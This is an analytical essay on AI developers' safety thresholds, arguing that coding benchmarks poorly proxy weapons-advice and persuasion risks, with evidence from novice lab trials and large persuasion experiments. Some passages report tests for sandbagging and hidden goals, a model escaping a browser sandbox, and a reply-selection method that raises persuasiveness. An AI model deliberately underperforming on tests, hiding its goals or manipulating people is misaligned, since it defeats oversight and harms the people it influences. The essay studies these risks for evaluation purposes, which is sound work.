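Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence. Neither is conclusive, since training on specialised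 data might also improve performance elsewhere.

Coding tests would be a much safer proxy in the deep world than in the contingent world. In the contingent world, their correlation with other tests partly reflects what developers choose to work on, so it might not hold for an ability that one company pursues and others neglect, or for a dangerous ability that developers try to suppress.

More importantly, these studies provide little evidence about the dangers themselves, because their benchmarks mostly test academic knowledge, reasoning, coding and computer tasks. Even hacking, the danger closest to programming, is almost missing from Epoch AI's general index, and the organisation had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cyber index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a criticism of the tests, many of which measure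 the same thing. A high correlation among similar tests does not guarantee that a test of manipulation would correlate with them too. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual, with answers the models have not seen in training, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. A good study of manipulation across many models would be one way to do this.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The scores of OpenAI's models on hacking challenges rose sharply during the same period, in the autumn of 2025, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have given almost no warning. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that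 the figures come from held-out parts of OpenAI's internal codebase. If that is right, the proposed measure of general intelligence, at least for now, measures how well models predict code.

### How the position of the alarm changes the result

Even a strong correlation does not help if the coding threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose every model has two standardised scores, one for coding and one for some other dangerous ability. On each scale the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The two scores jointly follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The coding threshold is 1, and a new model scores 0.5, so it is not flagged.

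If a model's standardised coding score is 0.5, the best guess for its score on another dangerous skill is 0.5r, where r is the correlation between the two scores. The standard deviation around that guess is √(1 − r²). If r is 0.9, the best guess is 0.45, give or take 0.44. A danger that begins at a score of 1 is then 0.55, or about 1.26 standard deviations, above the guess, and the chance that the model has already passed it is about 10%. If r is 0.6, the guess falls to 0.30, but the standard deviation grows to 0.80 and the chance rises to 19%.

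| The danger begins at | Chance it has begun, correlation 0.9 | Chance it has begun, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 40% |

Moving the danger point from 1 to 0.5 worsens the result far more than weakening the correlation does. When the danger begins at 0.5, the stronger correlation gives a slightly worse result, because it keeps the model's other score close to the danger point. With a perfect correlation, the two scores are identical, so a model that scores 0.7 on coding also scores 0.7 on the other ability. That is past the danger point but below the alarm threshold of 1. The alarm would miss every model between 0.5 and 1, even though coding skill predicts the other ability exactly.

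A developer could lower the alarm instead, but this becomes impractical when the correlation is only moderate. Suppose the danger begins at 1 and the developer will accept a 5% chance that a model just below the alarm is already dangerous. With a correlation of 0.9, the alarm must drop to about 0.3, where it would flag 38% of models. With a correlation of 0.6, it must drop to about −0.5, where it would flag 70%. The developer would then be sending most of its models for further study and might as well test for the other danger directly.

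These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has put coding and manipulation on a common scale or established where the danger begins on it, and real scores may not follow a normal distribution. The example shows why both the correlation and the position of the thresholds matter. Developers set each threshold according to the harm they fear in that field, so there is no general reason for models to reach the coding thresholds first.

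### The order in which models crossed thresholds

In OpenAI's early ratings, two models reached Medium for persuasion while still rated Low in the coding-centred categories, cybersecurity and model autonomy. The beta version of OpenAI's framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in those two categories, CBRN and persuasion. In the system card for GPT-4o, a safety document published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three. In the card for o1, from December 2024, it rated the model Medium for persuasion and CBRN and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

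The categories used the same labels but set different standards for them. To be rated Medium for persuasion, a model had to write material about as persuasive as an ordinary news article. To be rated Medium for autonomy, it had to reliably complete basic long tasks in digital settings not designed for AI models. The persuasion standard is plausibly easier to meet for a system trained on human writing. The ratings do not show that GPT-4o was better at persuasion than at acting alone, because the two abilities were not measured on a common scale.

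Later announcements had larger consequences, since each brought stronger safeguards.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | Precautionary |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biological and chemical | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Precautionary |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Judged to meet the threshold after testing |

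OpenAI made its biological and chemical designation seven months before its first cybersecurity designation. If the company had relied only on its coding-centred thresholds, its framework would not have required extra protection against weapons misuse during those months. This is the best practical argument against using coding tests in place of tests for other dangers.

The order in the table does not show that weapons ability grew faster than hacking ability, because the date of a precautionary designation depends on how good the developer's tests are as well as on the model. Studies of whether novices can carry out laboratory work are slow and expensive, so once a model does well on written questions, the developer stays uncertain for longer. Hacking is easier to test directly. If OpenAI had found a quick way in 2025 to rule out that its model could help novices, the order might have been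 different.

The evidence on Astra was more direct. OpenAI followed its inconclusive August assessment with expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

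No developer appears to have announced that a model has crossed an AI-research threshold, though agents are getting better at research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users. If abilities can be this uneven within AI research, a coding score is a doubtful guide to abilities in much less related fields.

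The order in which models cross thresholds also depends on how high each threshold is set. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help to novices, while its Critical level for AI self-improvement requires superhuman research ability or much faster progress. Models might have crossed a lower threshold for AI research first. The record is consistent with abilities that rose together but reached thresholds of different heights at different times, as in the example where the danger begins at 0.5 and the coding alarm is at 1.

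### Testing the same models for several dangers

A better comparison would test one set of models for every danger at the same time. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, came close to this in July 2025 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers in seven areas of risk. It drew a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. Models in the green zone, below both lines, were suitable for routine release with monitoring, while those in the yellow zone needed stronger safeguards and controlled release. The red zone would have required a halt to a model's development or deployment, but no model reached it.

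| Danger | What the laboratory tested | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Capture-the-flag challenges and autonomous attacks | Green for all |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model appears to share its developer's goal while pursuing another | Green for all |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifts in the opinions of people or other models after a dialogue | Yellow for most |
| Biology and chemistry | Laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and refusal of improper requests | Yellow not ruled out for most |
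| Strategic deception | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |

On the cyber tests alone, all 18 models would have qualified for routine release, including those in the yellow zone for persuasion. Critics of coding-centred thresholds predict this pattern. But the laboratory set the thresholds itself and called them preliminary, and it may have set a lower threshold for persuasion than for hacking. It also cautioned that its biology and chemistry result needed detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before anyone could make stronger claims.

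Two of the tests also measured something different from what their headings suggest. The test for uncontrolled AI research looked for hidden goals, so a green result does not mean that a model was poor at research. The biology and chemistry tests measured a model's tendency to refuse as well as its ability, so a knowledgeable model that refused dangerous questions could look safer than a less capable one that answered them. The comparison between hacking and persuasion is therefore the cleanest.

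The laboratory also published general test scores for its models, which show that a coding score can mislead. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Alibaba's QwQ-32b scored 90.0 and OpenAI's o4-mini 91.8. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require a model to use tools over several steps, they scored 8.5 and 61.2. GPT-4o scored only 51.0 on the programming test but 34.6 on GAIA, about four times QwQ-32b's score. Across all 21 configurations in the table, the correlation between the two tests is about 0.56, close to the weaker case in the worked example. The sample is small, and some models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. GAIA isn't a test of danger, but using tools over many steps is closer than solving programming puzzles to what an AI system would need to organise a harmful campaign.

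An updated version of the study gives some support to the view that abilities rise together. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and chemistry. They found that current reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier generations, and that general reasoning correlated strongly with success at hacking challenges. However, models still consistently failed hacking challenges that required long-range planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code).

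The persuasion tests in the update measured how far one model could shift another's opinion, which is only a proxy for influence over people. Liu and colleagues also trained models to resist such persuasion, which cut the opinion shifts by up to 62% without reducing general capabilities. A trait closely tied to persuasion thus changed a great deal while general ability held steady, though that trait was resistance to persuasion rather than skill at persuading.

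## Weapons advice

Weapons advice is the route to harm that needs no code and that developers guard most closely. Someone who already intends to kill many people, and who can get materials and a place to work, asks a model for the expertise they lack. The model explains published methods in terms the user can follow, helps plan the work and suggests why an attempt failed. The user does everything else, and no step requires writing code.

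### What advice can supply

Advice from a model mainly makes searching, planning and troubleshooting easier. Troubleshooting is where a model could most plausibly add something that a search engine could not, because the model can respond to an account of what went wrong, as an experienced colleague would, while a textbook describes a procedure that goes well.

Even with advice, somebody must still obtain materials and equipment, carry out delicate steps by hand and produce enough of the agent to do harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually acquire by practising or watching others. The danger from advice depends heavily on how far a conversation can replace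 that experience.

### How the thresholds describe the danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set two levels for weapons. Anthropic calls its levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological.

| Level | Who receives the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
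| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat; or the model, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological agent by itself |
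| Google DeepMind, critical | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | People or groups with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same novice at their lower levels. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Google DeepMind's threshold covers only actors with up to medium resources, so a model that helped only a rich and expert team would not meet it. The second half of OpenAI's Critical level is the only part of the table in which people do none of the hands-on work.

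OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves nuclear and radiological weapons in a research category, so a model that could help with a radiological device would not reach the High or Critical threshold. OpenAI says it might respond by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government, because some of the relevant information is classified.

OpenAI also uses biology tests to gauge a model's chemistry capability, since biological weapons could do more harm. As with coding tests, though on a smaller scale, testing one field may miss dangers in another. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, specialists rated its help with chemical weapons higher than the median rating for its help with biological ones. Different experts judged the two fields, and OpenAI's models may differ, but the result suggests a biology score could understate what a model can do in chemistry.

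None of the definitions specifies how many novices must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The proportion greatly affects how one interprets the evidence from laboratories.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an eight-week randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group of 76 had access to the internet alone. The other 77 also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

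Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it, and let them try as often as they liked. Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Three of them formed the core of the work: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

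Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI, (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily produce. The clearest sign of benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates in cell culture were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference.

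So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence about the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result from such a trial is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

After the main analysis, the researchers pooled data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate on that sequence was 6.6%, so AI might have reduced the novices' chances slightly, to roughly 4.6%, or more than doubled them, to roughly 15.5%.

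Participants' partial progress suggested a benefit from AI more consistently. The researchers split the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Reaching a later step does not mean producing anything, but an attacker could keep working beyond the eight weeks these participants had.

Whether a 1.4-fold increase crosses a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that the same ratio applied to the earlier example of an attack that would kill 100,000 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. AI would then add 40 expected deaths a year, which an assessor using Google DeepMind's definition might take seriously. Under OpenAI's definition, the test is whether the help "enables" novices to create a known threat, and an assessor could reasonably say that a change from 6.6% to 9% does not meet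 it.

Hong and colleagues made the trial easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and letting people do the tasks separately. Completing the sequence therefore did not show that anyone could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. But the participants also had limitations that people making a real attempt might not face. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and developers have since surpassed the models they used. The researchers caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

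### Why written tests give a different picture

Models of the same generation looked far more dangerous in tests done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. Some could consult several models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts working without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

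The 4.16 refers to correct answers and the 1.4 to completed laboratory tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the two studies used similar people and overlapping models, which makes the contrast hard to dismiss. It suggests that much of the help a model gives in answering questions does not carry over to laboratory work.

Some of a model's ability is lost when novices use it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, which means that people failed to get, or failed to trust, the models' best answers. In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues saw novices get useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggle with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. An expert might have caught these errors. The AI group submitted their first orders for materials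 sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the right materials at similar rates.

Tacit knowledge probably explains some of the rest, since watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture.

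A quiz that overstates how much practical help a model can give may lead to needless restrictions on legitimate biologists, but it doesn't make evaluators miss a danger. Misleadingly low scores could make them miss one, but the leading models score highly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221.

A written test can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable on two longer virology exercises, and Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81 on the second exercise. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gave credit for, not to a loss of ability. A developer that relied only on the 0.80 threshold would have mistaken a change in writing style for a reduction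 in danger.

A larger blind spot is the form the help takes. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may benefit more from augmented reality and other interfaces that demonstrate a technique. If a developer added live video coaching to an existing model, its quiz scores might not change, but it could become considerably more useful to a beginner in the lab.

### Trials that developers run themselves

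Developers have tried to get closer to real use by testing people with and without a model, but mostly on planning. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

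Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes trials with a much newer model. Those trials also produced documents rather than laboratory results.

| Exercise | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical agents | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift, with plans that were plausible on paper but limited by untested physics and problems of scale |
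| Catastrophic biological scenarios | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user | Moderate to high uplift at most stages, but no plan without critical gaps |
| Defence against a crop disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one |

In the biological exercise, teams reported the least help with acquiring and producing the agent, the most physical stages. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, although the exercise had more expert teams and a model about a year newer.

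Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. Graders estimated that the plans, which the teams wrote in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every team had the model, so the exercise tested whether specialist knowledge still gave an advantage once AI was available, and apparently it gave little. But only six teams took part, the task was defensive, and nobody tried out the plans.

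Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1. It treats the model as having passed, which is its default unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* records a similar precautionary designation. Anthropic reached a firmer conclusion on CB-2, judging that Mythos 5 fell short but was near the border, and that it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

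Two weaknesses weighed most in that assessment. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and it overlooked how errors accumulate over a long programme. Anthropic also noted that models generally do better on well-defined tests than in real work, an effect it knows best from software engineering. Anthropic could not check before release whether the model's biological designs would work.

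Anthropic reached the same pair of conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and again, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September. The outside commentary *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but criticises how much the determination relies on the subjective views of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, although it had for some others. These criticisms are serious because the threshold now depends on whether a model's ideas are good enough, and a handful of reviewers could easily disagree about that.

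### Where this route does involve code

Novel weapons depend on programming more than known ones do. Designing a new biological agent can involve computational biology, in which researchers write software to predict how a change in a genetic sequence will alter its function. Anthropic tests this ability on harmless sequences. In one exercise, the AI receives measurements, builds a statistical model from them and proposes new sequences, with access to a powerful processor and standard scientific software. Mythos 5 did better at prediction than 90% of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best participant.

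The commentary on Mythos 5.1 says this exercise probably still understates the model's ability, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic describes the exercise as an early indicator of an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for making a weapon.

A strong coding score would therefore be only a partial warning of progress towards CB-2, as a second exercise illustrates. Anthropic asked models to predict which modified virus shells would assemble correctly, and in some versions supplied training data that could mislead them. Several earlier Claude models did worse with the extra data than without it, while Mythos 5 performed about the same either way. Anthropic attributes the difference to better scientific judgement about which tools and data to use. The earlier models could write the necessary programs but relied on them when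 they should not have.

A novice who wants a known weapon needs little coding. Zhang and colleagues used eight test sets, of which two required basic programming and six consisted of questions and written answers. The core tasks in the laboratory trial required manual dexterity and sound instructions.

### Whether the frameworks miss this danger

The main developers do not rely on coding-centred thresholds to guard against weapons advice, so the criticism that those thresholds overlook it is weak against them. Anthropic went further than its own table required. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. The company was concerned that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

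*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers another reason for calm, arguing that small-scale misuse would probably happen and attract attention before large-scale misuse, so a developer could withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers. This is reasonable for dangers that grow gradually. It is less reassuring for a contagious agent, because a single success could cause large-scale harm, and withdrawing the model would not take back the advice already given.

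The more serious doubt is whether the thresholds capture further increases in danger after a model passes the first level. The next level at both Anthropic and OpenAI concerns new weapons or automated production. If models improved until half of all novices could complete the work that about one in twenty completed in 2025, that improvement alone would not cross another threshold. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry partly address this by calling for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The better the model, the stronger its safeguards must be for that argument to hold. But a developer can only make the argument honestly if it keeps measuring how much help novices get, and it has little reason to pay for another laboratory trial once it has classified a model at the first level.

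A smaller attack, such as a chemical attack that killed 30 people and injured 200, would fall far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. The safeguards on the most capable models should still block many requests for help with such an attack, because they can look much like requests for help with a large one. The thresholds leave the widest gap for a model that can help with a small attack but not a catastrophic one. It would not reach CB-1 or High, so its developer would fall back on general usage rules and refusal training. Google DeepMind's tracked level is the only one of the six written with such a model in mind.

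## Persuasion and manipulation at scale

Of the three leading companies, only Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold, although four recent sets of experiments on AI persuasion had more than 100,000 participants in total. All three have a weapons threshold, even though the most direct public evidence on whether AI weapons advice helps novices comes from one trial with 153 people.

The experiments leave little doubt that a model can change what people think in a short conversation. They are much weaker evidence that such persuasion will cause a catastrophe, which would require many people to act on their new beliefs before anyone intervened.

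### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 as Medium risk for persuasion in 2024. It dropped the category in version 2, on 15 April 2025, though some press reports from 2026 still list persuasion as a tracked risk.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its five criteria for tracked capabilities, but did not say which ones it failed. The right-hand column below shows how persuasion seems to fare against each criterion, though this is not OpenAI's assessment.

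| Criterion | OpenAI's definition | How persuasion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads to severe harm, and frontier AI enables it | A path exists on paper, but it runs through the choices of many people |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for severe harm | Researchers can measure changes of opinion, but not how closely these track severe harm |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Possible through panic, violence or refusal of medical care, but far beyond a typical influence campaign |
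| Net new | Nobody could achieve the outcome with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker | Propaganda is old, but a small group could not hold millions of individual conversations |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it | People can often correct a false belief, but not a death that it caused |

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles persuasion outside that framework. It restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. Its Model Spec also prohibits using its products to manipulate political views.

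The best argument for the change is that a developer acting alone can do little about persuasion. OpenAI believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions, so it helps steer C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such measures apply to content from any source, whereas an OpenAI threshold would affect only OpenAI's models. A framework that tries to cover every social harm might also give less attention to the few dangers that could kill thousands of people at once.

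However, OpenAI's replacement measures don't depend on how persuasive a model is. With a threshold, the company would have to test each new frontier model and strengthen its safeguards before releasing one that scored too high. Usage rules apply the same restrictions regardless of a model's persuasive ability, and investigations start only after misuse has begun. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but under the Preparedness Framework no result would require it to delay a release.

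The company also had the middle option of moving persuasion to its Research Categories, as it did with nuclear and radiological weapons in the same revision. That would have committed it to developing threat models and better tests. Its separate governance framework does list manipulation, but without graded levels.

Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. That was a fair description in 2024, but most of the large experiments came later, some of them after OpenAI's decision too.

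### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through conversations in particular high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably lead to more expected harm on a severe scale. The current version of the framework still marks the level as exploratory.

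The definition covers behaviour as well as belief, but it applies only to conversations with the model itself. A model that wrote thousands of posts for a human-run propaganda campaign would not reach the level by doing so. Google DeepMind also has a lower, "tracked" level for weapons but not for manipulation, so the framework has no category for manipulation that would cause significant but not severe harm.

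Google DeepMind does not recommend stronger security against theft of such models' weights. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms, and that society has ways of defending itself against large-scale misuse. Neither reason addresses whether manipulation is dangerous.

The argument from social defences holds only if somebody notices the campaign, and slow harm gives society more time to respond only if people detect it early. Journalists and rival politicians can see a television advertisement and answer it. Millions of private conversations, each worded differently, would be harder to observe, and the first clear sign might be a change in people's behaviour.

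### How far a conversation moves opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their average agreement with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 10-point effect might mean an average of 60 instead of 50, but it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

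GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversations averaging nine minutes than in a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A test that used only single messages would therefore understate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. Models prompted to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than facts. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring messages to each person.

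With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to result from making many claims and don't seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to fabricate information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

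These experiments did not include human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several recent models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

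| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written instead. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average in any group except possibly the canvassers, whom the researchers analysed separately.

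The advantage came largely from speed. The AI replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. This suggests that the models won by supplying more arguments rather than through special insight into people. Their lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation, where a model cannot deliver 300 words instantly.

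To influence millions of people, an organisation needs only a persuader that is reasonably good, cheap and available in large numbers. A model that merely matched an ordinary canvasser could change what such an organisation can afford, so a threshold set at superhuman persuasion might come too late.

### Why coding tests would not register the change

Persuasiveness rises with general ability when the range of models is wide enough. In the 2025 experiments, models with ten times the training compute were about 1.6 points more persuasive, or 1.8 points when all the models had the same post-training. This supports the view that coding skill and persuasiveness tend to improve together, since larger models are usually better at both.

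The relationship was much weaker among models post-trained by their own developers, where a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9).

| Model | Estimated training compute, relative to GPT-4o | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

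The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models thought to be far larger. In a head-to-head analysis, it beat the older version by 3.5 points, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. They attribute the difference to post-training. But they didn't test either version's coding ability, so OpenAI may have improved coding and persuasion together.

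Another part of the study separates them more clearly. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the main model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

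This method doesn't change the main model's weights, so the model would score the same on a programming test even though its effect on people had risen by about half. The same is true of the information prompt, which changes only the instructions. A coding test measures whether a program works, not how well a model chooses the argument most likely to persuade someone.

If a developer instead changed the weights by training a model to persuade, its coding score might rise or fall. This lends some support to the earlier worry that Google DeepMind could miss a gain in persuasiveness when it screens updated models, because the screening relies partly on general benchmarks.

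Training for persuasion does not always work. Training open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain. Selecting the best replies added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' models, perhaps because their replies varied less. The improved Llama model only matched a chatbot already available to the public. The Llama result is evidence that persuasion can improve separately from coding skill, but it does not show that a model weak at coding has ever been dangerously persuasive. In the Shanghai tests, most models crossed the warning line for persuasion and none did for hacking. This is consistent with the Llama result but depends on where the laboratory drew its lines.

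The Llama result also shows a problem that better testing would not fix. Someone who downloads an open model can add the selection method after the developer has finished testing, and a leading company's threshold would not apply to that person.

### Manipulative tactics and successful influence

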